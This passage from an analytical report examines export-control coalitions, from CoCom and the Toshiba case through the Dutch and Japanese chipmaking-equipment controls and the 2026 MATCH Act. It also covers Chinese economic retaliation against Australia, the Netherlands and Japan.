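Japan had already barred Toshiba Machine from trading with the Soviet bloc for a year, which King's College London estimates cost the company over $100 million. In the criminal case, a Tokyo court fined the company only $15,000 and gave two executives suspended sentences, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tokyo Blasts U.S. Action on Toshiba*. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading subsidiary, but investigators charged only one of eight suspects before the two-year time limit for prosecution ran out.

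Norway and Japan then tightened enforcement. Norway's government proposed a ten-year time limit and prison terms of up to five years, and planned to hire more licensing officers and customs specialists. Japan's legal authority to enforce the controls was in doubt. In 1969, after MITI stopped an association from sending 19 items to an exhibition in China, a Tokyo court ruled that the ministry could restrict exports only for economic reasons. MITI kept enforcing the CoCom lists, and exporters rarely objected. The Nomos Corporation, a Washington firm that studied the system around 1990, reports that a 1987 amendment gave the ministry power to restrict exports for international security. Japan also punished attempted violations, raised the maximum prison sentence from three years to five, and increased MITI's export control staff from 40 to 103. Nearly 2,200 companies set up internal compliance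 programmes.

Japan had kept its export control commitment for decades on weak legal authority, and gave it proper legal force only after a scandal. American pressure clearly helped. Parliament passed the amendment in September 1987, while Congress was still debating sanctions and almost a year before it imposed them. This fits Drezner's argument that coercion mostly works at the threat stage, although the scandal had also embarrassed the Japanese government at home.

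### How well CoCom worked

Toshiba is the best-known case of a firm evading CoCom's controls, but American executives told the Office of Technology Assessment that French, Japanese and West German firms did so regularly, often with their governments' help. Their evidence was mostly anecdotal. They often cited a sale of French semiconductor technology to Poland that had probably already helped the Soviet chip industry.

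*Economic Containment*, by the political scientist Michael Mastanduno, examines how the United States and its allies cooperated effectively on technology exports through CoCom. But his chapter *CoCom and American Export Control Policy* (1990) describes American officials as generally favouring broader and deeper restrictions than their allies did.

Leaks are a poor measure of how well the embargo worked, because they don't show how many sales it deterred. The Toshiba case suggests that Soviet buyers could not get restricted goods through ordinary sales. They had to find companies willing to lie to their own governments, which punished the companies when the lies came out. But the number of successful frauds is unknown, and a ministry with 40 staff could not have checked many applications closely.

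The allies' different reactions to the two disputes are better evidence. In 1982 Britain and France ordered their firms to defy Washington, while in 1987 Japan and Norway prosecuted theirs. The United States was angry both times, but it had imposed the pipeline ban on its own, whereas all the members had accepted the rule on milling machines and could see how it affected their navies. So Mastanduno seems right that cooperation was real, if the claim is limited to a fairly narrow list of goods with clear military uses. Even there, CoCom may not have changed policy much. When the Office of Technology Assessment asked European and Japanese officials what would happen without it, they generally said they would still control weapons but would probably relax the rules on industrial goods.

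The same preference for a narrow embargo shaped the response to Toshiba. In January 1988 CoCom's members agreed both to tighten enforcement and to shorten the embargo list, as the Los Angeles Times' *Allies to Tighten Export Controls* reported.

### The Wassenaar Arrangement and the lost veto

CoCom ended because its members no longer had a common enemy. The Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, and Western governments wanted Russia and its former satellites as trading partners. Keeping an embargo on them offered little security, and American threats or subsidies were unlikely to make up for that. The members abolished CoCom on 31 March 1994, though they kept many of its restrictions in national law for the time being. In July 1996 they set up the Wassenaar Arrangement, a larger group that aims to prevent dangerous build-ups of arms and sensitive technology anywhere and is not directed at a particular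 rival.

Wassenaar's members, who include Russia, agree on control lists by consensus, as CoCom's did, but each government decides alone whether to license a sale. A member that approves a sale after another has refused essentially the same one only has to notify the others, and only for some goods. Because Russia can veto additions to the lists, the United States had to arrange its chip controls outside Wassenaar. In CoCom, the United States could have formally blocked a Dutch or Japanese sale with a single objection, but it now has no such power.

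### Trade with the Soviet Union and trade with China

CoCom lasted 44 years, but that is weak evidence that a coalition against China could last as long, because CoCom's members had much less trade to lose. The Soviet bloc sold little that the West wanted, apart from fuel and raw materials, so it had trouble paying for Western imports. Western businessmen told the Office of Technology Assessment that they would not have sold the Soviet Union much more technology even without export controls. Japan's trade with all the Communist countries remained a small share of its total, whereas China is now one of the two largest export markets for both Japan and South Korea.

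The Soviet Union also had few means of retaliation. It could have cut off gas, but West Germany had arranged other supplies, and no other Soviet export was comparable to the magnets whose shortage stopped car factories within weeks in 2025. In the decision rule, p·r was therefore close to zero for most members in most years. Members also had a stronger reason to accept the controls, since Soviet forces were stationed in the middle of Germany and few people doubted that quieter submarines had a military purpose. AI chips are mainly commercial products, so they resemble the dual-use goods that CoCom's members argued about far more than the weapons they readily agreed to withhold.

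CoCom's members therefore seldom had to choose between the embargo and a large amount of trade. The clearest case was the pipeline, when Washington asked them to choose and the European governments chose the trade.

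## Dutch and Japanese controls on chipmaking machines, 2023 to 2026

The Netherlands and Japan have faced a similar choice since 2023, with far more trade at stake. On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted its companies from exporting advanced AI chips, and the machines that make them, to China. The controls would fail if the Dutch company ASML or Japanese companies such as Nikon and Tokyo Electron sold China the machines that American companies no longer could.

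### Why Washington needed partners

The American rules listed 11 types of machine that are useful only for advanced chips and that no foreign company could replace at the time. Chinese-owned plants that applied for one could expect a refusal. The rules also kept more ordinary machines from any Chinese plant that made processors of the 16-nanometre generation or newer, or comparably advanced memory. *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, published in early 2023 by the Washington think tank CSIS, estimated that China would need decades to replace the American machines on its own, but might need only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help.

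Dutch and Japanese firms had mostly stayed out of these product lines because developing them would cost billions and the American incumbents were strong. A Chinese market without American competitors might justify the expense, and the Dutch and Japanese firms could then use the revenue to compete with American firms elsewhere.

The United States still imposed controls before its allies did, because Chinese chipmakers were buying machines as fast as they could in anticipation of controls, and waiting would have let them buy more. CSIS adds that the Biden administration wanted to show it would not ask allies to bear costs it was unwilling to bear itself, an approach consistent with Martin's research on sanctions.

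### An understanding that nobody published

In late January 2023 the United States, the Netherlands and Japan reached an agreement. Some officials told CSIS that "understanding" was a better word than "deal", because the governments had not settled all the details. According to CSIS's sources, the Netherlands and Japan agreed to restrict exports of advanced lithography machines and to stop their firms from filling Chinese orders that US firms no longer could. All three governments kept quiet about the agreement and published no text, probably to make Beijing less likely to retaliate. Because of this secrecy, outsiders cannot check whether a later government has broken the agreement.

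The Dutch had already blocked ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China in 2019, under American pressure. Immersion DUV machines were harder to restrict. The Wassenaar export control list covered only lithography machines that use light with a wavelength shorter than 193 nanometres, which left out immersion machines because they use light of exactly 193. Russia could veto any change to that list, and an EU-wide ban needed every member's consent.

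EU law lets a member state require export licences on its own in certain cases, and the Dutch government used a clause on public security. The trade minister could issue such a rule without a vote in parliament, which was convenient for a coalition with a thin majority, but a successor could withdraw it just as easily.

### Rules that apply to everyone

The Dutch rule took effect on 1 September 2023. It requires an export licence for ASML's NXT:2000i and newer immersion machines, and for some equipment that deposits thin layers on a wafer. For lithography machines, the rule set a limit of 1.5 nanometres on overlay, the error in lining up each layer of a chip with the one below. Overlay matters because small errors add up when a chipmaker exposes the same layer several times. Two slightly older models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, were just too imprecise to need a Dutch licence.

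Japan's rule came into force on 23 July 2023 and covers 23 types of equipment for cleaning, coating, heating, printing, etching and inspecting wafers. The list is broader than the Dutch one because Japanese firms make a wider range of machines. Exporters can use a simplified licence for 42 friendly countries and territories, but sales to China need individual approval.

Neither rule names China. The Dutch rule applies to every destination outside the EU, and the Japanese one applies to all countries, though not equally. This approach is more tactful towards Beijing, and it leaves the important decisions to licensing officers. CSIS pointed out that the Dutch could move from judging applications case by case to presuming refusal without publishing the change.

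Both governments later extended their controls. The first important Dutch extension followed unusually direct American pressure. In October 2023 Washington began requiring American licences for shipments of the 1970i and 1980i to advanced Chinese plants, although ASML builds both models in the Netherlands. In September 2024 the Dutch government introduced its own licence requirement for them, so ASML could apply in The Hague instead. The Dutch added some measuring and inspection equipment in April 2025. By then Japan had added electron microscopes for examining chips and the technology for designing the newest type of transistor.

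Washington partly rewarded this in December 2024, when it extended the foreign direct product rule to more chipmaking machines but exempted those shipped from the Netherlands and Japan.

### Three countries change leaders

The Dutch controls have survived two changes of government. Mark Rutte's government collapsed in July 2023, a week after publishing the rule, which took effect under caretaker ministers. A coalition led by Dick Schoof, whose largest party was Geert Wilders's far-right PVV, took office in July 2024 and made both extensions before collapsing in 2025. Rob Jetten, a centrist liberal, became prime minister in 2026 and has kept the controls.

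Japan's controls also stayed in place when Shigeru Ishiba replaced Fumio Kishida as prime minister in October 2024 and when Sanae Takaichi replaced Ishiba a year later. This is a weaker test because all three belong to the Liberal Democratic Party.

The Netherlands and Japan kept their controls, and the biggest change was in the United States, which led the coalition. The Biden administration had revised its chip controls every year. *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, published in the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, reports that the rules on chips and chipmaking machines have had no substantive update since December 2024. The Trump administration has been reluctant to tighten them and has considered loosening some.

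This seems at first to count against the decision rule, since λ, the penalty for leaving, had presumably fallen. Inertia is one explanation. Another is that the controls had cost much less than ASML's shareholders might have feared.

### What ASML still sells to China

ASML's annual reports show that China accounted for 13.8% of the company's total net sales in 2022, the last year before the Dutch rule. The share rose to 26.3% in 2023 and 36.1% in 2024. Chinese chipmakers were stocking up on machines they could still buy, and ASML was filling old Chinese orders while other customers postponed theirs.

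According to press reports, China accounted for 29.1% of ASML's total net sales in 2025, which include servicing and upgrades, and 33% of its sales of machines alone. The difference suggests that ASML earned very roughly €1.4 billion from servicing in China that year.

*Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026) reports that ASML expects China to account for about 20% of its sales in 2026. China's share is falling faster than ASML's revenue there, because the company is growing quickly elsewhere. ASML expects total sales of €44–45 billion in 2026, according to *ASML Aktie* (2026), from the German investor site AktienCheck. A fifth of that is about €9 billion, compared with about €9.5 billion in 2025, €10.2 billion in 2024 and €2.9 billion in 2022. The controls changed which machines ASML sold to China, but its Chinese revenue roughly tripled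 while they were in force.

Most of the concern is about immersion machines below the original Dutch threshold. Nick Brown of the Center for Technology and Statecraft, a new American think tank, told ChinaTalk that China imported about 90 immersion systems a year in 2024 and 2025. That was close to two-thirds of ASML's immersion exports. He says the version China can still buy, the 1980i, can make the 7-nanometre processors in Huawei's AI chips.

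The Dutch have required a licence for the 1980i since September 2024, so they presumably approved many of the 2025 shipments. They may have had good reasons, since most Chinese plants make older kinds of chip. But a buyer can move a machine to another plant, or use it to print different wafers in the same one. The Dutch commitment became legally stronger in 2024, but it is hard to see much change in what coalition members actually sell.

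Servicing is another gap. ChinaTalk reports that the Netherlands and Japan let their companies service machines in Chinese plants even if they no longer allow sales of the same machine. American toolmakers such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA may not service machines in advanced plants, but ASML and Tokyo Electron may, including in plants known to produce advanced chips.

### The MATCH Act, step by step

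Members of Congress decided to close these gaps themselves. In April 2026 a bipartisan group introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version by 36 votes to 8 that month, according to the legislative tracker BillTrack50. The Senate text, the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), sets out a timetable that starts when the bill becomes law:

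1. Within 60 days, the Commerce and State Departments list the machines and Chinese plants that need controls. The list of machines must include every immersion DUV model. The plants include any Chinese-owned site making advanced chips, and all sites of five named companies, among them Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC.

2. American diplomats meanwhile ask the Netherlands, Japan and other suppliers to stop selling the listed machines to China, and to stop both sales and servicing at the listed plants. By day 90 officials brief Congress on progress and on incentives that might help.

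3. By day 150 the two departments certify one of two things about each supplier country. Either it has adopted equivalent controls, or diplomacy has failed and further delay would materially harm American security.

4. They may extend this deadline once, by up to 90 days, if the country is taking concrete steps to comply.

5. If they certify failure, the Commerce Department must require American licences for the country's machines and their servicing in the listed plants, and must refuse them. It must also bar other equipment and parts from those plants.

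The text exempts existing foreign-owned plants in China, an exemption that matters most to South Korea. An ally that later adopts equivalent controls can have the American ones lifted. If it then weakens its controls, the Commerce Department has to reimpose the American ones within 60 days of finding out.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), the version its sponsor put before the committee, is slower than the Senate text but harder to avoid. It gives allies 240 days to comply, with a possible extension of 60 days, and the act expires after five years. American controls follow if officials do nothing, because only a certification that every ally has complied prevents them. The Senate text requires the administration to certify that diplomacy has failed before controls follow, so an administration that disliked the law could keep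 finding that talks were going well.

American export controls normally don't apply to a foreign-made product bound for China if controlled American parts make up less than a quarter of its value. Both texts remove this exemption for chipmaking machines, so any American content is enough to bring a machine under the controls. They also cover machines containing any chip that American software or equipment presumably helped to make. It's hard to imagine a lithography machine that escapes both tests. The Commerce Department could instead restrict what ASML does with American components, such as the DUV light sources that its subsidiary Cymer makes in San Diego. ASML would find this harder to ignore than an order about a Dutch machine, because it could not easily build the machine without the light source.

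By July, when Beijing called the measures a threat to global supply chains, Congress had begun moving to attach the act and two bills on AI chips to the annual defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the three bills needed to clear negotiations. Maggie Eastland of Bloomberg reported that negotiators had made few changes but had softened the servicing rules. ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, instead of being banned outright from doing so. As of 4 December the bills were not law, because both chambers still had to pass the defence bill, as they have every year for decades.

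### Is a ban on the older machines worth its cost?

The best argument for the act comes from Brown's modelling. He assumes that China learns to make every other kind of chipmaking tool but still has to import lithography machines, which he considers the hardest to copy. With only the lithography machines it already has, China would reach at most about a tenth of American AI chip production through 2035, even if it used them all for AI chips. If it keeps importing 90 a year, it could nearly match American production within ten years.

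That second result depends on several developments that favour China, including a slowdown in American production. Brown, who supports the ban, doesn't predict that outcome. Under assumptions generous to China, the first result still suggests that stopping new sales would matter, even though Chinese plants already have more than 300 of the machines. ChinaTalk presents the resulting delay as time to deal with the risks of very capable AI, which is the safety case for export controls.

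The MATCH Act's sponsors emphasize fairness. *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, 2026) promises to "level the global playing field" for American technology. American toolmakers have a reasonable grievance, because they lost servicing contracts in plants where their Dutch and Japanese competitors still work.

The Dutch object mainly to the United States deciding what ASML may sell. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government told Politico such control was unacceptable between partners. Jetten adds that the necessary rules and agreements already exist. The rules do exist, but they have not stopped the sales that worry Congress. An American could also cite the 1970i and 1980i machines as a precedent, since Washington restricted their export from the Netherlands before the Dutch adopted a control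 of their own.

A Bernstein analyst estimates that a complete ban on immersion exports to China would put 16% of ASML's current revenue at risk, while JPMorgan expects an effect of around 10%, according to *ASML Aktie im Zangengriff der Politik*. But ASML says that it won't be able to meet all its customers' demand in 2027 and 2028, and some chipmakers already want to order machines for 2029 and 2030. It could probably sell part of the capacity it now uses for China to other customers. The ban would therefore cost ASML less during an AI boom than it would have in 2023, although buyers outside China may want different machines.

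ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, argued in October 2026 that the restrictions would speed up China's development of competing technology. The argument has some merit, because a Chinese plant that can buy from ASML has little reason to use a worse domestic machine, and a Chinese toolmaker has trouble improving without such customers. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, replies that Beijing will use ASML's machines to build its own industry and push ASML out in any case. Brown doesn't expect China to make adequate immersion machines in large numbers until the 2030s. If he is right, the competition Dassen predicts would arrive after the years that supporters of the ban care about most, but it would then be permanent.

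A servicing ban could backfire sooner. Critics quoted in IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) warn that Chinese engineers could take apart and copy machines that ASML no longer maintains. ASML engineers who visit a plant regularly also see what it is making, so the coalition would lose some information if the visits ended. The December compromise avoids part of this problem, depending on how many licences Washington grants.

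*Premier Holandii nazwał amerykański projekt ustawy o chipach skrajnie nierozważnym*, UA.News' summary of a Politico report, notes that Zeiss makes the optics for ASML's machines, that Trumpf supplies lasers, and that the US bill could cover both German companies. Both could lose business as a result, so Berlin has reason to treat the dispute as more than a Dutch one. EU trade ministers have told the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, that they oppose the bill.

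All of them worry about Chinese retaliation, for instance through the mineral controls Beijing has already used. IO+ reports that in 2026 China also adopted decrees threatening heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions. ASML might then have to break either American or Chinese law.

The act would change a partner's calculation in a way its sponsors may not have intended. If Washington can stop ASML's sales, the Dutch lose them whether or not they adopt the control themselves, so m no longer affects their decision. Retaliation still matters, because Beijing has more reason to punish a government that chose the ban than one that fought it and lost. After talks of his own, a Dutch minister said he saw no sign of Chinese retaliation and that Beijing regarded the act as an American matter, according to another AktienCheck article, *ASML Aktie* (2026).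 A Dutch government that privately welcomed the ban could therefore do better by opposing it in public and letting Washington impose it.

Adopting the control would at least return licensing decisions to the Dutch government. But it would have to refuse nearly every application, so it would gain little by making the decisions itself.

### American chips for Chinese customers

The same minister complained that the United States was letting very advanced AI chips go to China while demanding more restrictions from its allies. He had a good argument, because the Trump administration licenses sales of Nvidia's H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20, to Chinese customers case by case, and the US government takes a quarter of the proceeds. A Dutch voter might reasonably ask why ASML should give up its sales to China while the US government earns money from Nvidia's.

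By Brown's account of leverage, it is consistent to sell some chips but no chipmaking machines. A government that sells chips keeps the factories and can stop selling next year, but if it sells the machines, the buyer can produce its own chips for many years and the government has little control over how many. This is a better argument about long-term dependence than about safety, since a Chinese developer can train a model on an H200 today.

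The charge is also becoming weaker. Nvidia told investors in November 2026 that it had stopped selling licensed H200s and that they should expect no revenue from China, although it had sold $2.4 billion of less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October. Also in November, the Commerce Department restricted shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because Chinese firms had been renting computing power there (The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*).

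The two chip bills attached to the defence bill would go further. The AI Overwatch Act began as a way for Congress to review export licences. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved 42 to 2 in January would require officials to notify Congress 30 days before approving certain sales, and would let Congress block them (Kasanmascheff, in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). Eastland reports that by December the bill had become a proposed ban, lasting at least 18 months, on selling China chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell, which is one generation newer than the H200.

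The Chip Security Act is meant to prevent smuggling by stopping buyers in approved countries from secretly passing on advanced chips. It would direct the Commerce Department to require a way of tracking the location or inventory of such chips sent abroad. An industry group that includes Nvidia has called this tracking untested and possibly infeasible, although Nvidia announced in late November that some foreign cloud companies would have to use its tracking software.

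If all three bills pass, Congress will have asked American companies to give up sales alongside Dutch and Japanese companies, much as Washington did in 2022. But the administration could still license the H200, which the ban on Blackwell would not cover. The Dutch complaint would be narrower, though a single large H200 licence could revive it.

### From Beijing to Brussels

In Beijing on 25 November 2026, the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, told reporters that his government was trying to stop the MATCH Act. "We don't want unilateral decisions that have extraterritorial effect," he said, according to The News International's *Dutch minister comes forward about plans for US MATCH bill* (2026). A coalition member was publicly opposing the lead state's policy in the rival's capital. But Berendsen did not offer to lift any existing Dutch control, and he said the Netherlands would always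 make its own decisions on exports, which rules out taking instructions from Beijing as well as Washington.

The Dutch then sought support in Europe, and The Hague Insider's *Netherlands wins EU backing against US MATCH Act as Brussels weighs retaliation* (2026) reports that the European Commission and major EU countries backed them. Jetten called the proposal extremely unwise on 2 December while visiting Emmanuel Macron in Paris. Dutch members of parliament wrote to Congress that the proposal could undermine the technological lead it was meant to protect (The Hague Insider, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*, 2026).

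Despite the softer servicing rule, the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, said on 4 December that his government still wanted to stop the bill and would consider how to resist it if it passed. Trading Center's *ASML, l'Olanda respinge il compromesso USA sul MATCH Act* points out that a right to apply for a licence does not guarantee one, and that servicing old machines does not replace orders for new ones. The softer rule also did not address the Dutch objection of principle, because an American official would still decide what a Dutch engineer may repair.

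Europeans have talked about using the Blocking Statute, which the EU adopted in 1996 against American sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya. It forbids European companies to obey the foreign laws listed in its annex and lets them sue for damages those laws cause. The Commission would first have to add the MATCH Act to the annex. ASML could then tell Washington that it had no choice but to disobey the act, as European compressor makers did in the pipeline dispute of 1982.

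The EU could use its blocking statute to forbid ASML to obey an American order, but this probably wouldn't help the company much, because Washington might respond by withholding American parts. The Commission can also excuse a company that would suffer serious damage by disobeying the American order, and ASML would have a strong claim. When the EU last updated the statute's annex, in 2018, it added the American sanctions on Iran that Donald Trump had just restored. The French oil company Total still left Iran that August because it had too much to lose in the United States.

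## Chinese retaliation against Australia, the Netherlands and Japan

China has never punished the Netherlands or Japan severely for their controls on chipmaking machines. It has punished both countries for other decisions, and before that it punished Australia for several years. These disputes are the best evidence on how much harm Chinese retaliation does and whether governments give in to it. The evidence is indirect because none of the disputes was caused by an AI agreement alone.

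### Australian barley, wine and coal

In April 2020 Australia's government called for an independent international inquiry into the origins of Covid-19. China's ambassador soon suggested that Chinese consumers might stop buying Australian wine and beef. In May China imposed duties of 80.5% on Australian barley and stopped buying from four large abattoirs. By the end of the year it had put duties of over 200% on some wines and had stopped most imports of coal, timber and lobsters, mostly without announcing it.

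That November the Chinese embassy gave Australian journalists a list of 14 grievances, including Australia's call for an inquiry, its laws against foreign interference, and its 2018 decision to keep Huawei out of its 5G networks. The Huawei decision most resembles an AI commitment because it restricted trade in advanced technology on security grounds. But nobody can say how much of the punishment was for that decision.

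According to the Australian government, the restrictions covered goods that had earned about A$20 billion a year. In September 2021 the treasurer, Josh Frydenberg, said that exports of these goods to China had fallen by about A$5.4 billion over the year to June, while exports of the same goods to other countries had risen by A$4.4 billion. On those figures, exporters replaced about four-fifths of their lost sales, leaving a net loss of A$1 billion, or roughly 0.05% of Australia's economy. Rising world prices contributed to the increase in exports to other countries, so the figures probably make the switch look easier than it was.

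Coal and barley are easy to redirect because many countries buy them. When Chinese firms bought coal from other suppliers, some of those suppliers' old customers turned to Australia. Australian winemakers lost nearly all of their sales to China, which had been worth more than A$1 billion a year, and found few buyers elsewhere for that much wine.

China never restricted iron ore, Australia's largest export, because its steel mills could not have bought enough elsewhere. Iron ore prices reached a record in 2021, and Australia's total export earnings from China rose that year despite the restrictions on other goods.

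China resumed imports of Australian coal in early 2023, ended the barley duties that August, lifted the wine duties in March 2024 and readmitted lobsters at the end of that year. Australia had made only small concessions. The Labor government that took office in May 2022 spoke more politely to Beijing and suspended a complaint at the World Trade Organization in return for a Chinese review of the barley duties. But it kept the Huawei ban and stayed in AUKUS, a plan with the United States and Britain to give Australia nuclear-powered submarines. Australia had joined AUKUS in September 2021, while most of the Chinese restrictions were in force.

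A government that loses Chinese buyers can hold out for years if its goods sell easily elsewhere. Chipmaking machines have far fewer potential buyers than coal, although ASML currently has more orders than it can fill. Australia had less reason to be confident in its partners, because American mines sold China more coal during the dispute, and Canadian and French farmers sold China more barley. Nobody had asked them to promise not to increase these sales.

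### Car chips from Dongguan

China retaliated against the Netherlands by stopping exports rather than imports. Nexperia, based in Nijmegen, makes cheap, basic chips that carmakers use in very large numbers. The Chinese company Wingtech bought it between 2018 and 2020. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, intervened under the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no minister had used before. His order barred Nexperia from changing its assets, intellectual property, business activities or staff for a year, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025).

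Economic affairs minister Karremans told parliament in *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs, 2025) that Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, had been moving production equipment, money and knowledge to a foreign company he owned. The United States had also been pressing the Dutch to act. It had put Wingtech, Nexperia's Chinese owner, on an export blacklist in December 2024. Jacobs reports in *Dutch government hands chipmaker Nexperia back to Chinese owner after political standoff* that American officials threatened further measures unless Zhang left.

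On 4 October China blocked exports of Nexperia's finished chips. About 70% of the company's shipments had come from a single plant in Dongguan, in southern China, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026). The Dutch minister controlled the head office but couldn't make the Dongguan plant ship anything. Within weeks Honda had shut a factory in Mexico and Nissan had cut production at two plants. Honda estimated its loss at about 150 billion yen (roughly $1 billion), but there is no reliable total for the industry.

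China began to allow chip exports again in early November, about five weeks after the block started, and Karremans suspended his order on 19 November. The Government of the Netherlands' *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) describes the suspension as a constructive step in response to Chinese measures that had restored supply.

The Dutch government changed its policy under pressure, but it gave up less than it appeared to. In October an Amsterdam court had separately suspended Zhang as a director and placed nearly all the voting rights in Wingtech's shares under an independent administrator. Those measures stayed in force, so Wingtech did not regain control. Karremans could suspend the order with little risk because the court was already preventing most of what he feared. China has since complained that the Dutch government did too little to end the court case, according to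 tportal's *Nova kriza na pomolu?*, although Dutch ministers have no power to make judges drop a case.

A year later, Nexperia's head office and its Chinese branch are working against each other. The head office stopped supplying the Dongguan plant with wafers, and the Chinese branch declared itself independent and found other suppliers. Jacobs's *Nexperia and Wingtech feud escalates, raising new fears of global chip disruptions* describes a $300 million plan to expand a Malaysian plant and a goal of moving 90% of production sourcing out of China by mid-2026.

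Both sides have also gone to court. Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026) reports that a Chinese court froze 2.1 billion yuan (about $315 million) of assets, mostly Nexperia's, and that the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech in November 2026 to stop obstructing Nexperia or pay up to €300 million in penalties. Wingtech plans to appeal and says the ruling has no legal effect in China. Nexperia is seeking $2 billion in damages from Wingtech and others, and the Dutch court's appointed officials are looking for investors who might buy a stake, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026).

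The dispute concerned ordinary car chips, so it is weak evidence of how much economic harm the Dutch would accept to keep a control on AI. They kept their restrictions on ASML's machines throughout. The dispute does show how fast a cut in supplies can change a minister's mind, and that much of the damage can fall on countries that had no part in the decision, as it did on Honda's workers in Mexico. If Beijing wanted to overturn a Dutch export control, it could stop supplies to German carmakers and leave the German government to complain to the Dutch.

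The Dutch also found that American policy could change quickly. Washington had just adopted a rule extending its blacklist to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms, which would have included Nexperia. After Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in late October, the United States agreed to delay the rule, as Clark Hill's *China Hits "Pause" On Rare-Earth Export Controls* (2025) explains. The Netherlands had acted partly under American pressure, and much of that pressure disappeared while the dispute was still going on.

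### Licences for gallium, germanium and rare earths

China can also cut off supplies to foreign factories that don't rely on a plant in China, because it requires licences for exports of many minerals. On 3 July 2023 it announced that exporters would need one for eight gallium products and six germanium products from 1 August (Hamamoto (2026), in *Japan's Semiconductor Export Controls Explained*). The Dutch had published their machine controls three days earlier and Japan's were about to take effect, so many observers took the announcement as a reply to both. Exports of the two metals stopped in August and resumed as officials granted licences. Neither the Netherlands nor Japan withdrew its controls. This mild measure comes closer than any other Chinese action against a partner of the United States to retaliation for an AI-related control.

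A licence requirement gives officials wide discretion. The exporter has to name the foreign buyer and the intended use, and officials can approve the sale, refuse it or keep asking for more documents. They can slow shipments to one country without announcing anything, and a company whose application has been waiting for months can't prove that the reason is political. Beijing also learns from the applications which foreign factories depend on which minerals.

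As part of its trade truce with Washington, China has suspended two harsher measures: its December 2024 ban on mineral exports to the United States, which many observers saw as retaliation for new American chip controls, and the rare earth controls it announced in October 2025. The rare earth controls are suspended until 10 January 2027, according to Reuters' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, and the export ban is suspended until 27 January, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals*.

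The older licensing rules remain in force, including those from 2023 and the April 2025 rules on seven rare earths. Both suspensions were extended in November 2026 by only two months, so Beijing will soon have another chance to ask for something in return. America's partners also benefit from the suspension of the October controls, but they could lose it if Washington and Beijing clash over tariffs in negotiations that don't include them.

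### Japan in 2010 and since 2025

Japan has the longest experience of interruptions to mineral supplies from China. In September 2010 a Chinese trawler collided with Japanese coastguard vessels near the Senkaku islands, which Japan controls and China claims. Japan arrested the captain, and about two weeks later Japanese traders reported that shipments of rare earths from China had stopped. Beijing denied imposing an embargo, and some scholars doubt that the trade data show one.

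Japanese prosecutors released the captain on 24 September, citing relations with China among their reasons. No factory could have run out of rare earths by then, so if the cut influenced the prosecutors, it did so through the threat of later shortages. Shipments recovered only in November, two months after they stopped. Japan kept its claim to the islands, and in 2012 its government bought three of them from their private owner.

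Japan then set out to buy fewer rare earths from China. In 2011 a state agency and a trading company put $250 million into Lynas, an Australian mining company, in return for a share of its rare earths. Manufacturers recycled more of the metals and redesigned products to use less of them. China supplied about 90% of Japan's rare earth imports before the dispute. It now supplies around 60%, according to an estimate by Capital Economics in Reuters' *China Bans Dual-Use Goods Exports for Japan Military over Taiwan Remarks* (2026).

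Despite that average, the elements that are hardest to buy elsewhere still came mainly from China. On 7 November 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told parliament that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival and lead to a Japanese military response. China demanded that she retract the remark. When she refused, China warned its citizens against travelling to Japan and again stopped buying Japanese seafood. On 6 January 2026 it banned exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to Japanese military users and for any purpose that would strengthen Japan's armed forces.

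Under the ban, Chinese officials can also block a sale to a civilian firm if the firm might put the goods to military use, and can punish companies in third countries that pass the goods on, according to Greenberg Traurig's *China Imposes Escalated Export Controls on Dual-Use Items to Japan*. Japan Today's *China has stalled Japan-bound exports of various critical minerals* reports that by July China had also barred 40 named Japanese organisations from receiving any dual-use goods.

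China cut mineral exports to Japan selectively, according to Chinese customs data reported in The Straits Times' *Xi pressures Takaichi by throttling key China mineral exports to Japan* (2026). In the first five months of 2026, China sent Japan no dysprosium or terbium, which are used in high-performance magnets. Exports of yttrium, which is needed for chipmaking equipment, fell to about 1% of their 2025 volume, and exports of some forms of tungsten stopped. Exports of light rare earths, germanium and graphite continued. The newspaper suggests that Beijing was trying to hurt Japan without provoking the United States.

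Japan's total loss is unknown. In January an economist at Nomura Research Institute estimated that a three-month cut in rare earths would cost Japanese businesses 660 billion yen, or 0.11% of GDP, and that a full year would cost 0.43% (Asia Financial's *Japan Says China's Dual-Use Export Ban is 'Unacceptable'*). The actual loss is probably well below the full-year estimate, because the cut was partial, companies had stockpiles, and some found substitutes. Mitsubishi Materials, a large tungsten processor, now uses recycled material for about 70% of its needs.

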